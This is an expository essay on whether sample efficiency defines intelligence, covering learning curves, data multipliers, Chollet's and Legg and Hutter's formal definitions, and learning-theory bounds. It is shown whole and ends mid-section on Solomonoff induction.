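# Sample efficiency as a definition of intelligence, and whether recent AI progress has improved it

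## What sample efficiency measures and how it differs from capability

Sample efficiency measures how little data a person, animal or computer program needs to reach a given level of performance at a task. A child who recognises giraffes after seeing two pictures is more sample-efficient at that task than an image classifier that needs two thousand. Machine learning researchers also call this data efficiency, and it matters to them in practice because labelled examples cost money, robots gather experience slowly, and the supply of good text is limited. Some researchers also think that learning a lot from a little is close to what "intelligence" means, and the AI researcher François Chollet built a formal definition of intelligence around that idea in 2019.

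In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "one definition of intelligence is sample efficiency" and doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient over the previous few years. Models have still improved a great deal, which Patel attributes to developers giving them more and better data from many more kinds of work, and spending heavily on computation to produce it.

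Patel's argument combines a definition of intelligence with a claim about recent AI progress, and a reader can accept either without the other. Someone who defines intelligence by what a system can do may still agree that today's systems reached their current abilities by using more data. Patel does not deny that these systems have become more capable, where capability means what a system can do now, regardless of how much data it needed to learn it.

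### Learning curves

The standard tool for separating these things is the learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as a plot of performance on new, unseen cases against the number of training examples. More exactly, take a learning algorithm A, a problem P that generates examples, and a training set Sₙ of n examples from P. The curve is the expected error

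R̄ₙ(A) = E[R(A(Sₙ))],

where R is the error of the resulting predictor on fresh cases from P. The expectation runs over many possible training sets of size n, because a single lucky or unlucky set can mislead.

Many practitioners also use "learning curve" for a graph of one program's performance during a single training run, as it goes over its data repeatedly. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) calls that graph epoch-wise (an epoch is one full pass through the training data) and the true learning curve sample-wise. Only the sample-wise curve bears directly on sample efficiency, because each of its points comes from training afresh on a different amount of data.

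Sample efficiency can be read from the curve as D(p), the smallest amount of data with which a learner reaches performance p. A lower D(p) means higher sample efficiency at that target. Je and Raffel (2025) start from the same notion in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, and their experiment illustrates how much D(p) depends on the task. They further trained one language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 30 specialised tasks in law, medicine, finance and other fields, using between 50 and 5,000 examples for each. The model needed only a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy on some tasks and thousands on others. A figure for D(p) therefore means little unless the learner, the task and the target are specified.

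An invented example shows how efficiency and capability come apart. Learner A reaches 90% accuracy after 1,000 examples. Learner B manages only 60% after 1,000 examples but reaches 95% after 1,000,000. Suppose also that A levels off at 92%, whatever it sees after that, and fill in the remaining figures like this:

| Target accuracy | Examples A needs | Examples B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 1,000 |
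| 90% | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 95% | never reaches it | 1,000,000 |

After its million examples, B is the more capable system. A is far more sample-efficient at 60% and 90%, but B is more sample-efficient at 95%, because A can't reach that level with any amount of data.

Crossings like this are common. Viering and Loog cite a comparison by Perlich and colleagues of two standard methods, logistic regression and decision trees, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed in 15 of them, with the simpler logistic regression ahead on small samples and decision trees ahead on large ones. Any single-number summary hides these crossings. Je and Raffel score each task by the area under its curve, which is roughly the average performance across training set sizes. Viering and Loog warn that this area cannot distinguish a method that does well with little data from one that does well with a lot.

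Learning curves also don't always rise smoothly. Yan and colleagues found significant irregularities in about 14% of the curves in their database. Some learners got worse with more data, and others improved in a sudden late jump. A learner whose curve dips can pass p, drop below it and pass it again. Je and Raffel avoid this problem by crediting a model with its best result at any smaller budget. The database covers mostly classical algorithms on tabular data, so the 14% figure may not hold for language models.

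A system can become more capable because its developers added data, which moves it further along an existing learning curve, or because they found a method with a better curve. Patel claims that recent progress was mostly of the first kind. But a learning curve is defined for a fixed problem P, and a developer who replaces a poor corpus (the body of data a model trains on) with a good one changes the examples. D(p) can then fall while the learning method stays the same, so disputes about past gains depend on separating the effects of methods from those of data.

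### The data multiplier

Language-model researchers usually report sample efficiency as a ratio. The data multiplier of a new method is

D_reference(p) / D_new(p),

the number of times more data a reference method would need to match the new method's result. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, set out a procedure for estimating it. They measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. They count data in tokens, the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word.

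They begin by fixing a reference method and training it on several amounts of data, in their case 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million tokens from the domain they care about. Through the resulting losses they fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the amount of data:

L(D) = aDᵇ + c,

where b is negative and c is the floor that the loss approaches as data grows. Then they train with the new method, note its loss, and run the formula backwards to find how many tokens the reference would have needed. If the new method used 4 million tokens and the reference would have needed 8 million, the multiplier is 2. To compare two new methods they convert both losses into reference tokens and divide. Mixing general web text back in while training on scarce specialist data had a multiplier of up to 1.87 over leaving it out.

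The conversion magnifies small differences in loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this kind with exponents of about −0.23 to −0.24. On these curves, doubling the data removes only about 15% of the loss above the floor. Any method that removes the same 15% therefore counts as doubling the data, which is arithmetically correct but can make the change in the model sound larger than it is.

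The choice of reference curve matters little when the curves have similar shapes. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses the same procedure on the grounds that the fitted laws in Kim and colleagues' work have similar exponents and floors, so the ratio is much the same with any of them. The choice of performance measure affects the result more. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of models on the same 100 million tokens and combined their predictions. Its multiplier over a common baseline was 12.9 by loss, 16 by average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, and between 13.2 and 19.9 on the individual benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, a shorter version of the training had a higher multiplier than the longer one (17.0 against 14.7), but the two accuracies, 68.2% and 67.7%, differ by less than the margin of error.

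### Data, computation, energy and size

Patel's claim is about data, but evidence about computation is easily mistaken for an answer to it. A compute multiplier is the number of times more computation a reference method would need to match a given result. It can move in the opposite direction from the data multiplier. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) times the number of tokens processed. Training on the same text ten times therefore takes ten times as much computation as training on it once, but uses no new data.

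*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of limited data from that of limited computation. It compares ordinary autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it, with masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens. Earlier work had found that diffusion models need up to 16 times more computation to reach the same loss, but those models saw each token only once, so it was unclear whether they needed more data or more computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The autoregressive models did best after 50 passes, with a loss of 3.71, and then began to memorise the text. The diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and reached a loss of 3.55, so they learned more from the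 same data but took many more passes to do it.

How much of that advantage belongs to diffusion is less certain, because the autoregressive models may have been weakly tuned, which would exaggerate diffusion's efficiency. They ran with a conventional setting for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models trained on limited data was about 30 times higher. Experiments in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) produced similar gains from weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

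Using more computation to save data has become attractive. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year. They trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens, averaged their predictions, and estimated that this method would reach a data multiplier of 5.17 with unlimited computation. The best combination they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75.

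The same experiments show that model size is also distinct from sample efficiency. Larger models often learn more from each token during training, but the final model does not have to be large. When Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text generated by eight such models together, it kept 83% of the improvement. Energy use is even less related to sample efficiency. A chip that does the same arithmetic with half the electricity does not change D(p).

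### Learning in training and learning in use

A modern language model learns in several stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model adjusts its weights to predict each next token in a huge corpus. Post-training follows, using demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewarded attempts at problems. Training on rewarded attempts is a form of reinforcement learning, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. Patel describes this training as a way of manufacturing data. The model produces many rollouts, an automatic checker picks out the successful ones, and training makes those more likely. This works only if the model occasionally succeeds, which Patel thinks is why developers also buy so many demonstrations from human experts.

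A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but it can still learn a task from the prompt or the current interaction. This is called in-context learning, and it involves no change to the weights. For example, a user might invent a system of numerals, put five worked sums in the prompt and ask the model to solve a sixth. If the model gets it right, it has learned the task in context.

D(p) can be measured during training, as the data used to update the weights, or during use, as the number of examples or interactions a finished model needs before it can do something new. A model could take trillions of tokens to train and then learn the numerals from five sums. One reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the gap between models and people but objects that it concerns "the wrong loop", the training run.

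The objection does not apply to Patel's historical claim, which is explicitly about training, but it has more force against the definition. People talk to the finished model and might call it intelligent, so it seems odd to judge its intelligence only by the process that made it. But a finished model learns quickly in use partly because of its prior, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing the examples, whether built in or learned earlier. The model's prior came from those trillions of tokens. Whether to count them as part of the data it needed to learn a new task is a choice, and the same choice comes up with a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours after 16 years of moving about in the world.

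Some results bear on both sample efficiency and capability. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let trained models look up passages from standard pre-training datasets while answering questions. This raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, about as much as using five times the pre-training computation would have. Pre-training had evidently failed to extract a good deal of usable information from the text.

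### What counts as a sample

The remaining choice is which unit to measure data in. Pre-training researchers generally count tokens, and have to decide whether to count distinct tokens or all tokens processed. Mandal and colleagues used 100 million distinct tokens, but their longest training made 960 passes over them across all the models, processing about 96 billion tokens. Researchers who adapt finished models tend to count labelled examples. Kotha and Liang count only the 4 million tokens from the specialist domain, in runs that process 4 billion tokens in all. For programs that play games or control robots, the usual unit is the environment step, which is one action and its result.

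In reinforcement learning on language models, measured sample efficiency can differ by a factor of a million depending on the unit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in separate runs on one problem each. In one run, its score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later extended the approach to physics, chemistry and biology. Counted in problems, training on a single one is about as sample-efficient as learning can get.

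But the model attempted its one problem 1,024 times at every training step. In a run on a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail, it trained for about 1,400 steps before it started to overfit, which is more than 1.4 million attempts. Before any training on the sail problem, the model was already likely to complete every step except the final cube root, and 57.8% of its attempts gave 12.7 or 12.70, which is closer to the true value than the 12.8 in the answer key. Wang and colleagues add that the gain from some of the other single problems they tried may have come mainly from the model learning to format its answers as expected.

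## The case for and against defining intelligence as efficient learning

In the sail experiment, one training example was enough because the model could already solve nearly all of the problem. The number of training examples doesn't measure this prior ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes a definition of intelligence that accounts for both prior ability and how much the test differs from the training.

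The idea behind the definition is older than AI. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys earlier definitions and quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow, who defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter point out that views like Woodrow's divide people over whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. Chollet argues for Woodrow's view.

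### How developers can buy skill

The argument for this definition starts with chess. People use planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning to play chess well, and in the 1970s many researchers expected that a machine would need them too. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves, and what its builders had learned was of little use beyond similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but developers can give a program the same skill without making it good at learning.

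One way is to build the solution into the program. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ-test question and writes a program to do it, the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet thinks the program has no more intelligence than the ink and paper of a written proof.

The other way is to supply more data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game in a table, each with a good action beside it. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough entries it will play the game very well, but however many are added, it can handle only situations close to those it has stored. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were much like this program. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. Within days of OpenAI letting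 the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to control for both priors and experience, since unlimited amounts of either can produce almost any level of skill. This conclusion depends on judging that a lookup table good enough to win every game is not intelligent. Someone who considers the table intelligent has no reason to ask how it became that good.

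### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. With most subscripts left off, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

The average covers the scope, which is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and the system can learn. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator puts on solving it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to θ, so a system that often fails to reach θ has a lower score.

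The remaining terms measure information. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a string s, which computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity, and let H(s | r) be the length when the program gets r for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that solves the task at level θ. Then:

- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | starting system)] / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
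- Experience: E = Σ [H(Sol | system now) − H(Sol | system now, new data)] / H(Sol), summed over the steps of training. Only information that is relevant and new to the system counts. If a fast learner absorbs everything in 10 steps and a slow one needs 100, the last 90 steps add nothing to the fast learner's total.
- Generalization difficulty: GD = H(Sol | Train, starting system) / H(Sol), where Train is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. This is the share of the solution still missing from that program and the starting system together.

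Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. Suppose the training data are x = −0.75, labelled False, and x = 0.15, labelled True. The short rule "x is greater than 0" fits both. If the test includes x = −0.1, labelled True, the rule fails. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When the shortest program for the training data also passes the test, both GD and the task's contribution to the score are zero.

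In a hypothetical example of how the terms work together, two systems both reach 90% accuracy on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The task has value 1, each system has one possible curriculum, and each training example carries one bit of new, relevant information.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information at the start | 100 bits (P = 0.1) | 900 bits (P = 0.9) |
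| Relevant information from training | 900 bits (E = 0.9) | 100 bits (E = 0.1) |
| Training examples needed | 900 | 100 |
| Still missing from the starting system and Train | 600 bits (GD = 0.6) | 60 bits (GD = 0.06) |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score, 0.9 × GD / (P + E) | 0.54 | 0.054 |

B is nine times as efficient as A if we count examples, but A scores ten times as high under Chollet's formula. P + E is 1 for both, so the difference comes entirely from GD. B's developers had put 900 bits of the solution into it, which left at most 100 for it to work out. In general, GD can't rise much above 1 − P, so heavy priors limit the numerator as well as adding to the denominator. Slow learning lowers the score by raising the denominator instead. If A needed three passes through its 900 examples and learned nothing until the last, E would be 2.7 and its score would fall to about 0.19.

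### How plain sample efficiency differs

Sample efficiency, as Patel uses the term in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, measures only experience. It leaves out priors and generalization difficulty, and it counts raw data, whereas Chollet counts relevant new information. If a model learning chemistry also reads a trillion tokens of unrelated text, Patel would count all of those tokens, while Chollet would count very little of that text as experience.

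With this formula, it also matters less whether we count a language model's pre-training when it learns an invented numeral system from five sums, a choice discussed earlier. Only the part of pre-training that helps with numerals counts, and it goes in the denominator either way, under E if the learner is the untrained network and under P if it is the finished model. The choice still affects the numerator, because a model that starts out knowing most of the solution has little left to generalise.

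The two measures mostly agree when two learners start with similar priors and face the same task, because the learner that reaches the threshold with less experience scores better on both. This applies to comparisons between two training methods on the same corpus, but not to comparisons between a language model and a person, whose priors are very different.

### Intelligence as performance, or as knowledge

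Legg and Hutter reached a different definition. From the many they had collected, they concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version, universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments have more weight. One with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps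 a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it earns a little reward in a vast number of environments.

This measures performance, but fast learning raises the score. One of Legg and Hutter's example environments gives a reward of 2^(−k) in round k if the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that repeats the same action for ten rounds before learning to vary it has missed more than 99.9% of the available reward. Legg and Hutter say a quick learner could be called "data efficient" in this sense.

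Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about a machine described by the philosopher Ned Block, which passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list. Legg and Hutter say that if such a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care how it does so. For Chollet, a system that starts out with the answers has shown almost no intelligence. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on what the machine does.

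*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, gives the practical case for the performance view. If a system produces expert work across many kinds of paid jobs, demanding some further property before calling it intelligent can look like putting metaphysics ahead of an obvious fact. The weakness of this view is that whoever claims a system is intelligent usually also picks the tasks used to judge it.

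A third view makes knowledge part of intelligence. In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person has. Legg and Hutter object that a library would then seem to qualify as intelligent, and they require that a system be able to use what it knows. Psychologists following Raymond Cattell distinguish fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence. Chollet's definition is close to fluid intelligence. Aguilera Briones discusses a recent psychometric definition of general AI that includes both kinds, since it requires a machine to match a well-educated adult across the full range of human cognitive abilities.

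### The difficulty of measuring priors

Nobody can calculate P for a real system because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) adds that no computable function can approximate it to within any fixed margin of error.

Gurevich also shows that GD depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes H by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but that constant can greatly change GD because GD is a ratio. If 1 bit out of 100 is missing, GD is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the same ratio becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is nearly 1. The student replies that people could agree on a single language with very little built into it. That would rule out such extreme cases, though it would not make H computable.

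Legg and Hutter's definition has the same two problems. Its weights also use Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend it by distinguishing a definition from a test. The mathematical definition of a random sequence is also uncomputable, yet statisticians test sequences for randomness with finite sets of checks. Chollet could make the same defence, but it would weaken his case somewhat, because he offered his definition as one that researchers could act on.

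In reply, Chollet concedes that fully measuring priors would be unworkable, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and up to the same threshold of skill. To compare people and machines, Chollet would use tests that assume only the knowledge developmental psychologists think humans have from birth, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet introduced in the same paper, follow this plan.

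The reply works when comparing two methods that both train from scratch, but it is much weaker when comparing a language model with a person. If a puzzle needs only basic geometry, a person's schooling may not matter much, but a model can still use whatever it picked up from millions of puzzles online.

Deciding which priors to hold constant is also hard. Chollet says that built-in assumptions about how to learn are part of intelligence, so a test should control only for knowledge about the world. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, since the human ability to navigate in two dimensions could count as either. His formula doesn't make this distinction, because P covers the entire starting system, including the learning procedure. Any part of the procedure that happens to suit the task therefore counts as a prior.

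Gurevich thinks the algorithmic theory is not essential to Chollet's approach but can inspire it. This seems right, because the verbal definition and the rules for fair comparison still work without the formula, although they can only be used to rank systems under stated conditions, not to give them an absolute score.

### Computation

The formula has no term for computation. By this measure, a developer who trains a dozen models on the same text hundreds of times and averages their predictions has made a more intelligent learner, no matter how much computation that took. Many people would hesitate to call a machine intelligent if it needed a year of computing to learn a card game from three demonstrations.

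Chollet acknowledges the omission and lists computation, time, energy and risk as costs that others might add, and some have. *A Matter of Time* (2026) compares a system's gain in competence with its costs in data, energy, development and time, and also considers how well the system sustains itself in the meantime. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the number of actions a system takes in a new environment to represent all the resources it uses, though this doesn't limit how much the system computes between actions.

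Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive about brain size and energy, but data are different because a lack of data is often part of what makes a situation new. A doctor facing an unknown disease may have plenty of computers but only six patients. This is a reason to give data a special place in the definition, though other resources still matter when choosing a method.

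### Systems that no longer learn

Suppose a program diagnoses illness as well as the best doctors, but its weights never change and it remembers nothing from one patient to the next. Because it acquires no new skills, defining intelligence as efficient learning implies that it has no intelligence at all, which many people will think is wrong.

Chollet's formalism separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, and only the learner can be intelligent, so the diagnosis program would be the product of an intelligent process. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, takes the less drastic view that the program has zero current learning efficiency but not zero intelligence. Djordjevic measures efficiency as the useful information a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates, and distinguishes it from capability, the share of environments in which the system succeeds.

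A toy example shows why it is worth measuring both how efficiently an agent learns and what it has already learned. Two agents each see two bits, only one of which matters for choosing the right action. The first agent stores the rule, and the second memorises all four combinations. Both are perfect on the training cases, but across 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant bits, the first has a success rate of 1.00 and the second 0.54. Neither is still learning, so a measure of current learning efficiency would rate both at zero, even though what the first agent learned is more useful.

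The same difficulty arises with people. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites evidence that children learn better than adults and infers that, on this definition, human intelligence declines with age. An adult would learn contract law faster than a child, but Chollet's formula counts the adult's existing knowledge as a prior, so this example only partly resolves the difficulty. The definition doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence here.

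A definition of intelligence as efficient learning may not have to match ordinary usage if it turns out to be useful enough. Chen borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Carnap's example was "fish", which zoologists redefined to exclude whales because the narrower sense was more useful to them.

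Chen argues less convincingly that the definition would place machines far above humans because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But memorising quickly only shows speed, and a task that only requires recall has no generalization difficulty. Chen also describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computation, whereas Chollet complained that unlimited data hide how well a system learns.

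### The choice of tasks

Any score for learning efficiency depends on what the system has to learn. Aguilera Briones thinks tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Defenders of these tests answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for ordinary people, so failure reveals a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds that reasonable, but adds that someone still chooses how strict the test is.

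Chollet accepts the dependence and builds it into the formula through the scope and the values ω. He does so because, under the No Free Lunch theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Human intelligence also suits some tasks far better than others. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore wants to compare machines with humans on tasks that matter to humans, and rejects the single universal scale that Legg and Hutter proposed.

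Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, while their measure favours simple environments. Their measure therefore avoids the theorem, but favouring simplicity is also a choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) presents a definition similar to Chollet's but does not use humans as the standard of comparison, arguing that doing so restricts testing to human tasks. It recommends minimising the time a system takes to adapt.

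The definition also requires choosing a threshold θ. Chen points out that two students' learning curves can cross, in which case which student counts as more intelligent depends on the threshold. Reporting results across several tasks and thresholds is more informative than reporting one number, as is also true for measures of performance.

### Learners without knowledge

If intelligence is supposed to explain why some people and machines get more done than others, defining it as efficient learning seems to miss much of the explanation, because the definition leaves out knowledge. A newborn baby may be a superb learner, but it doesn't know enough to give legal advice. Inefficient learning may also work very well for developers when they can spread its cost over millions of users.

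Part of the reply is that Chollet was defining intelligence, not usefulness, and his formula does include skill, since a system that never reaches the threshold on a task gets no credit for that task. Legg and Hutter emphasize performance, but they also concede that the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately comes from experience, and that intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

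Another part of the answer to the objection is that an efficient learner with no knowledge at all could not exist. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that nothing can learn from data without making assumptions about them, and Chollet thinks that people learn efficiently because their inborn assumptions suit the world. But it then seems odd that the formula counts priors against a learner, since they make quick learning possible. Counting them makes sense for measuring what a learner added to its starting point, but an employer choosing between two trainees would only want to know which one will pick up the job sooner, and would welcome any head start.

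### What the definition is good for

Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down entirely to efficient skill acquisition, but thinks it is hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of it. Chollet doesn't claim more than that, and says that other definitions may be valid in other contexts. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant wanted to know what real phenomenon it corresponds to. A reasonable answer is how well a learner copes with a task that nobody prepared it for. Two systems with the same exam results can differ greatly in this ability, and nobody can tell from the results without also knowing how much preparation each system had.

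That makes the definition useful to people who build and test AI, because it gives them a reason to keep test tasks secret, to report how much training data a result took, and to ask how much of a higher score came from new examples of the same kind of question. Chen notes that it also lets researchers without a huge corpus show they have a better method, but worries that it could draw effort away from systems people need now.

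The rules for a fair comparison are more useful than the formula when assessing Patel's claim about recent progress. If two methods start from the same point and must reach the same level on the same task, the one that needs less data is the better learner. Researchers can establish that without agreeing on what intelligence is.

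## What theory says about learning from few examples

Prior knowledge can take the place of data, and learning theory shows how much data a given amount of it can replace.

Suppose a program has to learn a rule that separates spam from other email. It starts with a finite list H of candidate rules, which theorists call hypotheses, and one of them is correct. It sees m random emails with correct labels and picks any rule that gets them all right. *Introduction to Machine Learning* and other textbooks teach a simple bound on how many emails are enough, which appears in this form in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024):

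m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here |H| is the number of rules on the list, ε is the highest error rate on new emails that the user will accept, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample leads to a worse rule. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, credits Leslie Valiant with introducing this kind of analysis in 1984.

In the proof, a rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a random email right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m emails right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

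If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, then 20 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 1,480, examples are enough for a list of 2^100 rules. For a list of 2^10 (1,024) rules, about 231 are enough. The learner with the shorter list can use about 1,250 fewer examples because it has ruled out nearly all the rules in advance. Each bit of prior knowledge, which halves the list, saves about 14 examples at this error rate.

That works only if the correct rule is still on the list. A less drastic approach is to keep every rule and give each a prior probability P(h), as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) do in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so the bound is lower when the correct rule has a higher prior probability. If the learner always picks the most probable rule that fits the examples, and the correct rule had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, then 231 examples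 are again enough, however long the list is. If that probability was 2^(−1,000), the bound rises to about 14,000.

Noise also increases the number of examples needed. When no rule on the list fits perfectly, the class notes give a bound of (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples for finding a rule close to the best one available. For 2^100 rules, that is about 59,700 examples, 40 times as many as when a rule fits perfectly.

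These bounds give an amount of data that is enough even in the worst case, so a learner may need far less. They are especially loose for neural networks. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) treats ln|H| as proportional to the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would then need about 220 billion examples to guarantee 5% error. A larger model would need more, but in practice larger language models reach a given loss with less data.

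The bound goes wrong here because it treats every function a network could represent as equally likely, while real networks strongly favour simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave simple number sequences much higher probability than complicated ones, and that even GPT models with random weights had some of this preference. With a prior that favours simplicity, the same kind of bound can give useful guarantees for models with more parameters than training examples.

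### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet used to argue against a universal scale of intelligence, implies that no single prior suits every problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state it for classification in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every possible labelling of a finite set of inputs is equally likely, then every algorithm has the same expected error rate on inputs it hasn't seen. That rate is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels it is 50%, the same as guessing.

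If four inputs each have a label of 0 or 1 and a learner knows three of the labels, exactly two complete labellings fit what it knows, one with a 0 for the fourth input and one with a 1. If all labellings are equally likely, the three known labels therefore give no information about the fourth. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on the same assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow.

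In another version, which Goldblum and colleagues take from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly while a different learner does perfectly. This version doesn't average over problems.

Neither version prevents one learner from being very good at all the problems people care about. Almost all of the labellings in the averaging version are noise. At most one string in about 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more, whereas real datasets can usually be compressed a great deal. To test how widely a preference for simplicity helps, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned them well enough for the theory to guarantee most of their accuracy.

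Lattimore and Hutter prove that an algorithm can beat guessing if simpler labellings are more likely. They call this result "extremely weak", since it doesn't say by how much, and they add that a good prior can fail if the examples are badly chosen. For example, suppose the correct label for each of the 16 four-bit strings is its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will find that "always 0" is the simplest rule that fits, and will get the other eight wrong. If it sees a random half of the strings instead, it will probably find the correct rule. The learner and the number of examples are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of examples.

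### Solomonoff induction

Around 1960, Ray Solomonoff worked out what a learner could do with a very general prior and unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program of length K bits gets a prior weight of about 2^(−K), the same weighting that Legg and Hutter later gave to environments. To predict the next symbol, the learner takes a weighted average of the predictions of all the programs that have reproduced the data so far.

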